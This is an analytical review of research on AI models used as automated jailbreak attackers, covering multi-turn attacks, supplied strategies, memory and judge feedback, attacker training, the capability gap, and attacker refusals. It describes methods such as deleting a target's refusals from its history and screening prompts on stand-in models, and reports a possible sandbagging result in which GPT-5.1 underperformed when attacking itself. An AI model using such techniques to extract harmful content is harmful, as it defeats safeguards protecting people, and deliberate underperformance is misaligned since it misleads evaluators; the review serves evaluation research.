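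GPT-5.5 can evidently write effective attacks without special training. But an attacker who plants an instruction does not have to persuade a target that replies, and the competition's goals differed from the harmful requests in a jailbreaking test. None of these experiments tests a 2026 frontier model given only a harmful goal and a conversation with the target, and there may be no public test that does. The multi-turn scores for attackers such as DeepSeek-R1 are more than a year old, and current models may score differently.

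### How soon the successes come

Many successes come early in the conversation, even when the attacker is allowed ten turns. When Mixtral attacked itself in the experiments by Kour and colleagues, the average harm score rose over the conversation, but the gains diminished after three or four turns. When the attacker had to open with the harmful question, the most harmful reply was seldom the first and more often came in turns two to four, after an initial refusal. The first reply was often the most harmful when the attacker could choose its opening, because it had put its cover story into the first message.

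Hagendorff and colleagues saw something similar with stronger models. Their three successful attackers often reached high harm scores within the first few turns against permissive targets, and all the attackers except Grok 3 Mini peaked before turn ten. The researchers still expect longer conversations to produce more jailbreaks, because an attacker could try more approaches, but they did not test this.

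In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 conversations of up to ten turns against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four ended in a jailbreak, three on the first turn and one on the second. In the others, the targets mostly settled into refusing by turns six to ten. The attacker was not zero-shot. It had been trained on single-turn attacks, which may have made it better at opening messages than at following them up. The sample is also tiny, so the Wilson interval for the jailbreak rate is wide, from 11% to 52%.

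A jailbreak that succeeds on the first turn is a single-turn jailbreak, even if the test allowed more turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues show that a conversation can add a lot, since Qwen2.5 14B's ASR rose from 33% with one message to 60% with up to five turns. But the ASR from a multi-turn test does not by itself show how much the attacker gained from reading and answering the target's replies. Testers could make this clearer by reporting the turn on which each success occurred.

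### How attackers fail

Models asked to attack sometimes refuse. In preliminary runs, Owiredu-Ashley found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, and so trained a dedicated attacker. That attacker also refused three times, always in conversations meant for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini received no message on those turns, so it faced fewer attacks and may look more robust than it is. In a test that scores the attacker, such refusals count as failed persuasion, even though the attacker didn't try to persuade anyone.

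Reasoning can make refusal more likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that reasoning models with safety training often identified the task as adversarial and censored their own output, or reasoned at such length that they lost track of the task. Qwen3.5 9B began near zero, as the table above shows, and reached 71% with a single message after training. The training both overcame the model's tendency to refuse and taught it to attack, so the improvement cannot be attributed to either effect alone.

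Yet removing a model's refusals does not make it a good attacker. A version of Qwen2.5 14B with its refusals removed scored 55% over several turns, slightly below the ordinary model's 60%, so refusals were apparently not limiting that model's score.

Other attackers stop attacking once they have succeeded. In the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds after obtaining harmful content, although its instruction forbade this. At other times it just summarised what the target had said. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and ask nothing more. Stopping early does not hurt the attacker's score when one top-scoring reply is enough, but it lowers an average taken over all ten turns.

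An attacker can also stray from its task. Bullwinkel and colleagues often saw attackers in multi-turn training answer the harmful request themselves instead of getting the target to do it, and gave such messages no reward. Owiredu-Ashley describes trained attackers that gradually abandoned their goal during a conversation. To counter this, Owiredu-Ashley added an explicit instruction to keep pursuing the goal.

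Qwen3 235B failed mainly by telling targets which persuasive tactics it was using or listing the questions it intended to ask, after which the targets refused. Unlike its confusion over roles, mentioned earlier, this failure is hard to blame on an unclear instruction, because the instruction told the attacker to keep its strategy secret. Doing so is arguably part of the skill that the test is supposed to measure.

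## How much do supplied strategies, feedback and memory add?

Training gave attackers the largest measured improvement, followed by telling them why their earlier attempts failed. Supplied strategies also helped, but the main study of them also gave the attackers extra attempts. Most of the comparisons similarly change two or more things at once, and none starts from a fully unaided attacker in a multi-turn conversation.

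### Strategies from human experts

Kritz and colleagues at Scale AI ran the attackers described earlier through repeated cycles of planning, attack and debriefing. In the debriefing, the attacker read the judge's report on where the conversation had fallen short and rated its own attempt. It had up to ten cycles per strategy, and its earlier failures with that strategy stayed in its context.

The first of the nine strategies just told the attacker to pick its own. Experienced human red-teamers wrote the other eight, most of which disguise the request as something else, such as fiction or technical work. The attacker received these eight only for goals it had failed to reach with its own strategies, so the study can show how many goals each attacker reached with its own ideas and how many more it reached with the experts' ideas.

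The paper charts this split for each attacker but gives only two of the success rates as numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 97.5% of its goals against GPT-4o, and o3 reached 60.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more robust target. The experts' strategies added more against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against GPT-4o, and reasoning models needed them less than other attackers did. The one clear exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet against o4-mini, where it gained a lot from the strategies despite being a reasoning model. This surprised the researchers.

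Both patterns may partly reflect how much room was left for improvement. An attacker that already reaches 90% of its goals against GPT-4o can gain at most ten percentage points from any strategy. Reasoning models started from higher scores, so they also had less to gain.

A bigger problem is that the supplied strategies came with more attempts. An attacker using its own strategies had up to ten conversations per goal, while one that went through all nine supplied strategies had up to 90. At six turns per conversation, that is up to 540 messages to the target instead of 60. Suppose each set of ten conversations has an independent 20% chance of reaching a goal, whether the strategy is supplied or the attacker's own. The attacker would then reach 20% of its goals with the first supplied strategy and 87% with all nine, even though the experts' strategies were no better than its own. Real goals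 differ in difficulty, so the true effect of extra attempts would be smaller, but it could still be large. Zhang and colleagues found in *MT-JailBench* that sampling repeatedly from one strategy can work about as well as using many. A fairer control would give the attacker another 80 conversations with its own strategies.

Attackers using their own strategies also had help, in the form of general guidance. That guidance may have already covered some of what the experts' strategies contained, in which case the study understates how much an unaided attacker would gain from those strategies.

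How a tester supplies the strategies may matter too. When the Scale AI team gave the attacker the whole set and let it choose, it did less well than when they assigned the strategies one at a time. Attackers may be poor at judging which strategy suits a goal, so listing strategies in the system prompt, as Hagendorff and colleagues did, might add less than assigning the same strategies in turn.

### Memory of failed attempts

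Kritz and colleagues also measured how success grew as the number of cycles per strategy rose from one to ten, using 50 goals and GPT-4o as the target. Attackers usually failed in the first cycle. With ten cycles, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached almost all 50 goals, while Claude 3.5 Haiku reached at most 20%. Most attackers needed at least six cycles to be useful, and further cycles added less and less.

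These curves are consistent with attackers learning from their failures, but an attacker with no memory would also produce a rising curve, because each cycle gives it another attempt. The study doesn't include such an attacker for comparison.

*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. In its system, R³, a judge model reads each reply from the target, scores its risk from 0 to 100, decides whether the attacker has reached the goal and adds a short explanation. If the score does not beat the best so far, the software normally deletes the exchange from the target's history, so the target never sees its own refusal. The attacker keeps a short running summary of what it tried, why that failed and what remains to try. Each run allows at most 20 queries to the target, including those later deleted.

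The researchers then removed parts of the system while keeping the attacker (Mistral Large, from February 2024), the judge and the query limit the same. The last column gives the share of goals reached in at least one of five runs.

| Version | Does the target forget failed exchanges? | What the attacker knows about failed attempts | Success over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | A running summary | 51.1% |
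| Explanations instead of a summary | Yes | The judge's explanations | 48.3% |
| No memory of failures | Yes | Nothing | 36.1% |
| No deletion | No | A running summary | 35.6% |

When the target had no record of the failed exchanges, telling the attacker about them raised its success rate by 12 to 15 points. The form of this memory made little difference. The number of attempts was the same throughout, so repeated sampling cannot explain the gain.

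But deleting the target's refusals was just as important. When the target could still see them, an attacker with a full summary did no better than one that had deletion but no memory of its failures. Only the last row covers ordinary conversations, in which both sides remember everything. The study did not test an attacker with neither deletion nor a summary, so it does not show how much the summary adds in an ordinary conversation.

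A user can delete exchanges when their own software sends the target the full history with each message, as it does with many programming interfaces. Novikova and colleagues point out that a service could prevent this by keeping its own record of refusals. A tester interested in ordinary multi-turn persuasion should report this ability as a separate advantage.

The samples are also small. Each figure in the table averages one test against Llama 3 8B, where the reported percentages imply only 15 goals, and another against GPT-4o with about 90. The two tests count equally, so one goal in the smaller test moves the average by 3.3 points, and the 2.8-point difference between the summary and the explanations is negligible. The 15-point gap between the full system and the version without memory is more convincing, but a larger test could easily give a different figure.

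Memory can also mislead an attacker. In some failed R³ runs, the attacker kept changing direction and the summary recorded the new topic as the productive one. The attacker then preserved its recent progress but neglected its original goal.

### Lessons carried from one goal to another

An attacker can also remember what worked on earlier goals. *ATTCK-R* compares its full system with GALA, a multi-turn method that already plans strategies and adapts to the target's replies. Both had up to eight turns and three retries per goal. The targets were nine models with an added safety prompt, and the attackers were three sizes of Qwen3.

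On average, GALA reached 60.8% of its goals. Replacing its planner with one that tracks the state of the conversation and plans several turns ahead raised this to 63.8%. The full system, which also has a library of tactics saved from earlier runs and can resume a failed conversation from a promising point, reached 70.6%. The tactic library accounted for most of the improvement in success, while resuming conversations mainly saved time.

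These gains come on top of a method that already gives the attacker plenty of help, so they are weak evidence of how much an unaided attacker would benefit from a first piece of help. The comparison matched turns and retries but not computation. The full system used about 53,000 tokens (word fragments that the models process) per conversation, compared with 32,000 for GALA.

Giving an attacker its earlier successful prompts doesn't always raise its success rate. In one variant of Jailbreak-Zero, the method described by Hu and colleagues at Meta, half of the attacker's instructions included a successful prompt from earlier in the run and a request to pick a different topic. The range of topics grew, but the average success rate fell from 21.1% to 16.3%. Because the instruction was meant to increase variety, this result isn't evidence against examples in general, but it does show that the effect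 of a saved prompt depends on what the attacker is told to do with it.

### Feedback from the judge

The memory results are also the best available evidence on feedback. In the R³ experiment, the attacker's memory of its failures came largely from the judge, and passing on the judge's explanations raised success from 36.1% to 48.3%. An attacker that worked out for itself why a message had failed might gain less or do nearly as well, but no version of the system tested this.

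The judge's explanations seem to be more useful than its scores. Novikova and colleagues found that, on the HarmBench goals, a risk score above the lowest band (0 to 20) on one turn made success on a later turn two to five times as likely, but further increases added little. The score could be used to tell that the target had begun to engage with the task, but it was a poor guide to how close the attack was to succeeding.

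Following the score too strictly did some harm. A new exchange normally had to beat the best score so far, so a conversation that scored above 80 without succeeding had almost no way to continue. The attacker spent its remaining attempts on exchanges that the software deleted. Only 8.7% of these conversations went on to succeed, compared with 18.8% of those whose best score was between 40 and 60. Giving an attacker numerical scores may therefore mislead it as well as help it.

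Feedback can also inflate the measured gain. In both R³ and *ATTCK-R*, the same judge gives the attacker feedback and decides whether the attack succeeded. Some of the gain could come from attackers finding replies that this particular judge counts as successes, without making the replies any more harmful. Kritz and colleagues reduced this risk by also requiring each success to pass a second judge, whose verdicts the attacker never saw.

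### Training the attacker

Hu and colleagues compared an untrained attacker with a trained version of the same model. The test was single-turn, so it measures how much training improves one message but not how much it improves a conversation.

The attacker was Gemma 3 27B and the main target was Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 14 categories of harmful content, the untrained attacker received a description but no strategies, and wrote 20,000 prompts. The target answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as successful only if the judge found all five answers unsafe. The success rate is therefore the share of prompts that worked, which is a much stricter measure than the share of goals reached after many tries.

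The team trained the attacker with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of outputs to make a model more likely to produce the preferred one. The preferred prompts had worked on this target, and the others had mostly failed. Average success rose from 21.1% to 56.2%, and the number of categories in which more than a tenth of the prompts worked rose from nine to 13.

Part of the improvement carried over to new kinds of harm. The team trained the attacker only on the nine categories where it had already done fairly well, and success rose two- to fourfold both on these and on the five categories left out. With more than 3,000 training examples per category, however, performance on the unfamiliar categories got worse, apparently because the attacker had overfitted to what worked in training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, training helped much less with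 unfamiliar kinds of goal. The spread of the benefit probably depends on how different the new goals are from those used in training.

The version with the highest success rate covered slightly fewer topics than the untrained attacker. When the team removed near-duplicates from the training examples and favoured prompts that resembled those of real users, the attacker covered many more topics but its success rate fell to 48.4%. A trained attacker's success rate can therefore depend on whether its developers wanted the most jailbreaks or the widest variety.

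Training also requires a great many queries to the target before the test begins, and an attack budget counted from the first test message leaves these out. The comparison holds the model fixed, but the trained version also has practice, knowledge of the target and far more queries in total.

Some of that knowledge can go out of date. In another experiment, the team trained the target to refuse earlier successful attacks, then retrained the attacker on the updated target. After two rounds, the trained attacker's success rate had fallen from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the untrained attacker's from 21.1% to 13.7%. The trained attacker still succeeded more often, but only with fresh access to the target in each round.

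### Tools and outside knowledge

There is much less evidence on tools. None of the experiments above gave the attacker a search engine or let it run code, so they don't directly measure how much either would add. A search engine would probably help partly by finding published strategies, in which case the results on supplied strategies are a rough guide.

In a separate test on HarmBench, Hu and colleagues added a screening step, which is the closest thing to a tool in these studies. Their untrained attacker wrote 1,000 prompts for each goal. The researchers tried each prompt ten times on two small stand-in models, had a judge score the replies and sent only the best 30 to the real target. At least one of the 30 succeeded for 99.5% of the goals against GPT-4o and for 96% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

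The 96% is far above the 60.5% that o3 reached against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Scale AI study, even though o3 had expert strategies and could hold conversations. Screening many attempts may therefore make up for a lack of strategies. But the two studies used different attackers, judges and budgets. Isolating the effect of screening would require a test that sent 30 unscreened prompts to the same target. Although the attacker that scored 96% was zero-shot in the usual sense, its score depended on about 10,000 replies from stand-in models for each goal.

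Evidence on how much knowledge of the target helps is also indirect. Repeated cycles and training both give the attacker this knowledge, but always along with extra attempts or practice. Giving an otherwise unaided attacker a short description of the target's defences would be a simple and more informative experiment.

### Which attackers and targets gain most

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare when the starting rates differ. Suppose help of some kind doubles the odds of success, which are p/(1 − p) for a success rate of p. An attacker that starts at 5% would rise to about 10%, one at 50% to 67%, and one at 95% to 97%. The table therefore shows how much each change multiplied the odds. These multipliers are rough because most of the rates are averages over several tests.

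| Change | Success before and after | Odds multiplied by | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better planning (*ATTCK-R*) | 60.8% to 63.8% | 1.1 | The planner also tracks the state of the conversation |
| Saved tactics, added to planning (*ATTCK-R*) | 63.8% to 70.6% | 1.4 | The attacker can also resume failed conversations |
| Explanations of failures (Novikova and colleagues) | 36.1% to 48.3% | 1.7 | Memory and judge feedback arrive together |
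| Training, single-turn (Hu and colleagues) | 21.1% to 56.2% | 4.8 | The attacker also gains knowledge of the target, from many earlier queries |

Training is well ahead even on this scale. Supplied strategies are missing because the Scale AI study doesn't allow a comparable calculation.

How much the help adds depends on the target. The next table compares R³ with three published multi-turn methods: Crescendo, which escalates gradually; GOAT, which draws on predefined strategies; and ActorAttack. All had the same query limit. The figures are the percentages of HarmBench goals reached in at least one of five runs. The first column of results shows the best of the three published methods for each target.

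| Target | Best published method, large attacker | R³, small attacker | R³, large attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 36.7% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.2% | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.3% | 17.8% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.2% | 13.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 13.3% | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The large R³ attacker gained most against the two GPT-4o models and least against Claude 3 Haiku. This doesn't fit the simple rule, which the Scale AI results might suggest, that help matters more against robust targets. GPT-4o had little resistance left in the Scale AI study, whereas every target in the R³ study still resisted most attacks. Help probably adds most when the attacker has much room to improve and the target can still be persuaded.

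These comparisons are between whole systems, so they can't show which part of R³ caused the improvement. The paper's headline improvement of "up to 53%" is a difference of 53 percentage points from the weakest published method with an attacker of the same size, on the set of about 15 goals.

GPT-5.5 is the only recent frontier target in these studies, and help added little against it. With a safety prompt in place, the success rate rose from 55% with GALA to 61% with the full *ATTCK-R* system on one set of goals, and from 58% to 60% on another. The second gain is smaller than the 2.5-point error the paper estimates for its judge. The safety prompt had a much larger effect, cutting GALA's average success rate across all targets from 89.6% to 60.8%.

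Good help can make up for a smaller attacker. In the table above, the small R³ attacker beat the best published method with a large attacker against all six targets. On the 15-goal set, it did so against only three and tied against one.

Strategies, feedback and memory help much less when the attacker can't use them or refuses to attack. In the Scale AI study, GPT-4o was willing to attack but wrote poor attacks even with all three. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept returning to refusals. *ATTCK-R* reports that Llama 3.3 70B produced usable attacks for only 16% to 21% of goals, depending on the target. More tactics would not raise that share, although a clearer statement that the test was authorised might.

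Capable attackers probably now benefit more from information about the target than from experts' strategies. Reasoning models in 2025 needed those strategies less than other models did, and newer ones may need them even less. But they still can't predict how a particular target will respond, so training on that target, or an explanation of why the last attempt failed, should remain useful for longer. This is a prediction, since none of these studies used a 2026 frontier model as the attacker.

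## What ability in the attacker does the score reflect?

A high score mainly reflects general capability, at least among models that don't refuse to attack. A capable model that does refuse will score close to zero. Social skill probably helps too, but the existing data can barely separate it from general capability. It is also unclear how much attackers rely on jailbreaks memorized from their training data.

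### General capability

The best evidence on capability comes from a large study of attacker-target pairs by Panfilov and colleagues. They tested 22 attackers ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, after removing the attackers' refusals so that every one would attempt the jailbreak.

The attackers followed four published methods. PAIR and TAP repeatedly revise a single message, Crescendo escalates gradually over a conversation, and PAP applies supplied persuasion strategies. An attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench goals, and a goal counted as reached if any attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and target, the team took the highest attack success rate (ASR) of any method, though not every pair was tested with every method. They then averaged these rates over the targets to get the attacker's score.

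The team compared these scores with results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. It covers subjects from physics and engineering to law and psychology, and most questions offer so many options that random guessing scores only about 11%. The 22 attackers scored between 15% and 62%. Their average ASR rose almost in a straight line with their exam score, with a Spearman correlation above 0.84. (A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they match exactly.)

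The correlation was weaker, at 0.67, when attackers used PAIR alone on a smaller set of pairs, and 0.62 when the team switched to ClearHarm, a set of requests about catastrophic risks. The smaller set may have contained less varied attackers, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the 0.84 figure is based on the best of several methods, averaged over many targets, so a test with one method and a few targets will probably show a weaker correlation.

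Some of the weakest attackers had trouble producing an attack at all. Each method required messages in a fixed format, and the team counted a malformed message as a failed attempt. The smallest models were often incoherent or repetitive once they no longer refused. Among the weakest attackers, the trend therefore partly reflects whether a model can follow a template. Stronger attackers rarely have that problem, so this part of the trend probably doesn't extend to them.

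With enough support, a small model can also come closer to a larger one than the trend might suggest. Using the full *ATTCK-R* system, Qwen3 0.6B reached 65% of its goals and Qwen3 8B reached 76%. Qwen3 32B scored about 71%, below the 8B model, if the three attackers count equally in the paper's overall average of 70.6%. The system's planning prompts and stored tactics may have provided some of what a more capable attacker would otherwise work out itself.

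### The gap between attacker and target

An attacker's success also depends on how capable the target is. Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap δ as

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here a and t are the MMLU-Pro scores of the attacker and target, written as fractions. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p). A positive gap means the attacker is more capable than the target. On the logit scale, a rise from 40% to 60% is about as large as one from 90% to 95%, which makes sense if the last few marks are the hardest to gain.

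For each target, the team then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of all its attackers:

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^−(kδ + c))

The slope k controls how quickly success changes with the gap, and c sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. In the paper, the constant for the typical curve has the opposite sign. The first version of the paper gives k = 1.5 and c = 0.7 for a typical target.

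If an attacker scores 60% on MMLU-Pro and its target scores 40%, their logits are 0.41 and −0.41, so δ is about 0.81. Then kδ + c is 1.92, and the predicted ASR is 87%. If the two models swap roles, δ becomes −0.81 and the predicted ASR falls to 37%. If both models have the same score, δ is zero and the predicted ASR is 67%.

These predictions assume up to 25 attempts and the best of two or more methods, so they are much higher than the chance that a single conversation succeeds. The formula also implies that the success rate stays the same if attackers and targets improve at the same rate. A tester who keeps the same targets for several years should expect newer attackers to score higher, even if they do no better against targets of their own generation.

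Panfilov and colleagues tried four definitions of the gap. One based on the ratio of the two exam scores fitted slightly better than the logit, explaining 66% of the variation for the average target, against 64%. They kept the logit because they expect it to work better as models approach full marks. That is reasonable, but few of the models they tested scored near full marks, so the shape of the curve there is still mostly an assumption.

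### The targets that do not fit

The early Llama models were far harder to jailbreak than their exam scores would predict. This table shows the ASR that each target's fitted curve gives for an attacker with the same MMLU-Pro score.

| Target | Predicted ASR for an equally capable attacker |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% |
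| o3 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95% |

Panfilov and colleagues attribute the early Llama models' robustness to heavy safety training, and left all four out of the typical curve. But robustness varies a lot among the other targets too. An attacker would reach more than twice as many goals against an equally capable Qwen2.5 32B as against an equally capable Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and problem-solving, and a developer can make a target more or less resistant without changing either.

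The curves also fit some frontier targets poorly. They explain roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in ASR for most of the open models, but only 29% for o3 and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every attacker tested was less capable than these two, so the study has no results from the upper half of the curve.

### The forecast for human red-teamers

Panfilov and colleagues used the typical curve to predict how well human red-teamers will do against future models. They treated a red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, their figure for human experts. By the formula above, red-teamers would achieve about 67% of goals against an equally capable target, 39% against one that scores 95%, and 13% against one that scores 98%. If future models have safeguards as strong as those of the early Llama models, their success rate would fall sooner.

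The direction of this forecast is more believable than its numbers. An exam score is a questionable measure of a language model's skill at jailbreaking, and a worse measure of a person's, since someone may be excellent at manipulating chatbots and know very little chemistry. The paper acknowledges that people apply what they discover on one goal to the next, which its simulated attackers could not do. Near the top of the exam, scores of 95% and 98% differ by only three questions in a hundred. If some of those questions have faulty answers, a small error in the score produces a large error in the forecast.

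### Why the trend may differ for unaided attackers

All the attackers in the study had help. Their instructions described an established attack method and, for some methods, included examples written by people. In PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, a second copy of the attacker model also acted as a judge and gave them scores on their progress. The trend therefore shows that more capable models are better at carrying out a supplied method, whereas an unaided attacker also has to think of one.

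The link with capability could be stronger for an unaided attacker. Weak models may be able to follow a good plan but unable to come up with one, and the reasoning models tested by Kritz and colleagues needed expert strategies less than other attackers did. The link could also be weaker, because the most capable models tend to come from developers that train them to refuse this kind of work. Until someone tests the same 22 attackers with only a goal and a conversation, the safest conclusion is that capability probably helps an unaided attacker, but how much is unknown.

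### Social and persuasive skill

Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' ASRs correlated most strongly with their scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, and generally less strongly with their scores in STEM subjects. They suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness, and they want developers to test for these abilities as carefully as for hazardous technical knowledge.

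The comparison offers little support for that explanation. Models that do well in one subject usually do well in all of them, as the paper points out. Across the 22 attackers, the published scores for psychology and physics correlate at about 0.94. If ASR correlated at 0.90 with psychology and 0.85 with physics, that difference could easily be due to chance, given so few attackers and such similar subject scores.

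The way the team ran the exam could also have weakened the correlations for science. The attackers had to answer without working through the problem first, which hurts more on a physics calculation than on a psychology question. Some of the science scores also changed oddly when the team removed the attackers' refusals. For example, Qwen2.5 32B gained 18 percentage points in chemistry, while its psychology score fell by three. If the science scores are noisier measures of ability, they will correlate less with other measures, including jailbreaking.

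Even a clean result would show only that attackers who know more about psychology do better. Answering exam questions about persuasion is different from persuading anyone. (A psychology lecturer is not necessarily a good salesperson.)

PAP, the attack method built around persuasion strategies, was the least effective of the four overall, although it did relatively well against the better-defended targets. It had no way to revise a message after a refusal, so its poor overall result may reflect that limitation more than any weakness in persuasion.

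*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models using an attacker model that tried four families of technique without a human expert. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from methods in which the attacker rewrote its prompt in response to refusals, usually succeeding within one or two rewrites. But the three targets differed mainly in how well they resisted persuasion. Persuasive skill may therefore add little to an attacker's score against one target and a lot against another, and an average over targets would hide this difference.

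A direct test would measure persuasion separately. Researchers could have each attacker try to persuade another model to change its answer to a harmless question, such as which of two equally good holiday plans to recommend. They could then check whether the more persuasive attackers also jailbreak more often than others with the same MMLU-Pro score. This would need many attackers, chosen so that persuasiveness and general capability are less closely correlated.

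### When the attacker will not attack

A model that refuses to attack gets a low score whatever its ability. The score can be split into two parts:

ASR = w × s

The attack success rate (ASR) is w × s, where w is the share of goals the attacker makes a real attempt at and s is its success rate on those goals. An attacker that attempts 90% of goals and succeeds on 40% of those has an ASR of 36%, while one that attempts 30% and succeeds on 80% of those has an ASR of 24%. The second attacker ranks lower, even though it may be more skilful.

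The search for attackers in *ATTCK-R* shows how large this effect can be. The instructions presented the task as red-teaming, but of the models tried, only the Qwen3 family consistently complied across the full range of goals. Llama 3.3 70B produced usable attacks for at most 21% of goals, so its ASR could not have exceeded 21%, and most of those attacks were weak. Qwen3 0.6B, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters, reached 65% of its goals with the full system.

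In the tests by Panfilov and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B with its refusals removed scored 59% on MMLU-Pro, close to the best of the 22 attackers. If a ranking by ASR included the model with its refusals intact, the model would place near the bottom, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability to attack.

*ATTCK-R* treats this as the main limit on how far its findings generalise. It says its results describe what a compliant attacker can do and may not apply to more capable models or models with different safety training. It also suggests varying the attacker and reporting both the share of goals each one attempts and the ASR it achieves, which would supply the two parts of the formula above.

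An attacker's unwillingness is sometimes harder to see than a refusal. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. After each failed attack, the target explained what had stopped the attack, and either the target or a separate copy of the same model used that explanation to write the next one. The target refused to write attacks on itself on 47.8% of tasks, while the separate copy refused on 13.9%. The overall success rate was 46.2% when the target wrote the attacks and 63.2% when the copy did.

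GPT-5.1 failed in different ways in two setups. In one, refusals rose from almost none to 84%. In the other, the model refused on only 3.6% of tasks when attacking itself, but its success with direct requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues think the second result is consistent with sandbagging (performing below one's ability) but make no claim about the model's intentions.

Another possible, more ordinary explanation is that the separate copy was better equipped, since it had a record of earlier attacks and a context devoted entirely to attacking. The experiment is also unusual because the agents attacked themselves, while an unaided attacker in a jailbreaking test normally faces a different model. Still, it shows that the same model can be willing to attack in one context and unwilling in another, so a test that uses one prompt measures an attacker's willingness only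 for that prompt.

### Ways to deal with refusal

Researchers have handled unwilling attackers in several ways, and each one changes what the score means.

| Approach | What the score then describes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Test only willing models | The ability of models that happen to cooperate | Excludes many safety-trained models |
| Remove the attacker's refusals | What the model could do for someone who had removed its safety training | May change the attacker's other abilities |
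| Persuade the attacker to cooperate first | The attacker's ability, if the persuasion worked | Some models need more persuading than others |
| Leave the refusals in and count them | What a user would get from the model as released | Half-hearted attempts can look like lack of skill |

Using only models that don't refuse to attack is simple and adequate for comparing methods of attack, as *ATTCK-R* does. But it is a poor way to compare attackers, because the excluded models aren't a random sample. They probably include many of the most capable models, along with those whose developers took the most care over safety.

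Removing refusals comes closest to measuring ability by itself. When Panfilov and colleagues did this, MMLU-Pro scores changed by no more than four percentage points, but scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell by up to 18. Qwen2.5 72B had the largest drop, while Llama 3.3 70B lost almost nothing. Since an attacker has to follow instructions about its role and the format of its messages, removing refusals may have handicapped some models more than others.

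Some of the altered attackers also answered the harmful request themselves instead of getting the target to answer it, and the team had to correct this before the main experiment. Because the result describes a modified model, it is more informative about openly released models, which users can modify in the same way, than about models available only through a company's service, which ordinary users can't. *ATTCK-R* did not remove refusals, partly for lack of time and partly because its researchers think such work belongs in settings with controlled access.

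Kritz and colleagues took the third route, using a preliminary conversation to persuade the attacker to cooperate. Persuading a model in this way might make it perform worse than usual. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that frontier models keep their abilities after a jailbreak. If this also holds for the ability to attack, the persuasion need not lower the score. But the score also depends on the tester's skill at persuasion, because an attacker that the tester fails to persuade will look weak even if it is capable.

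Counting refusals separately suits an unaided test best because it requires no extra help and no change to the model. The tester reports w and s alongside the overall ASR. But s can mislead when an attacker attempts only some of the goals. The attacker may refuse the most harmful goals and attempt the milder ones, which targets are also likely to comply with more easily. Two attackers' values of s are therefore comparable only on goals that both attempted.

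The tester also has to define a refusal carefully. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of models trying to break into a computer system, recorded refusals as a separate outcome, but its software also labelled some server errors as refusals, including errors caused by an overloaded service. These errors could have made a model look more cautious than it was.

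If researchers can get a version of the attacker that doesn't refuse, testing both versions would be better than choosing one. The ordinary version's score reflects what the model will do for a user, and comparing the two scores shows roughly how much ability its refusals hide.

### Recall or reasoning

An attacker can succeed by remembering a jailbreak from its training data or by working out what the target will respond to. Researchers usually can't tell which from the transcript. Even a familiar tactic such as flattery could come from general knowledge of how people deceive one another, and a message that looks original may be based on a forum post the researchers never saw.

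The link with MMLU-Pro doesn't show whether the attacker's score reflects knowledge or reasoning, because the exam tests both. A model that has learned more from its training text will probably know more about law, psychology and jailbreaks.

A second control experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues provides some evidence that recall is not enough. They gave their usual attack instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a model that does not reason at length before answering, chosen because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse. On a random subset of requests, only four of the 900 replies it drew from targets got the top harm score, and the average score was 0.89 out of 5. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, the average was 1.85 over the full set of requests.

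DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as V3, so the two can probably recall much the same literature about jailbreaking. Both also had the same list of persuasion techniques to work from. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates. This is the most natural reading of the result, but the comparison covers only two models, and their training differed in more than reasoning. A model that plans before it writes may also be better at retrieving a suitable jailbreak from memory, in which case reasoning and recall would both contribute to its success.

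Researchers in mathematics have a cleaner way to rule out recall. In 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* describes a test of whether an already released model could have found one. The model came out nearly a month before the announcement, so its training text could not have contained a public disproof, and the researchers switched off web search. The model produced a correct or essentially correct disproof in all eight trials.

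This approach is harder to apply to jailbreaking. The conjecture had no published disproof before a certain date, but nearly every persuasive tactic resembles one already published. An attacker tested on a target released last week could still succeed with a trick from 2023. The researchers need a target with a weakness that the attacker can't have read about.

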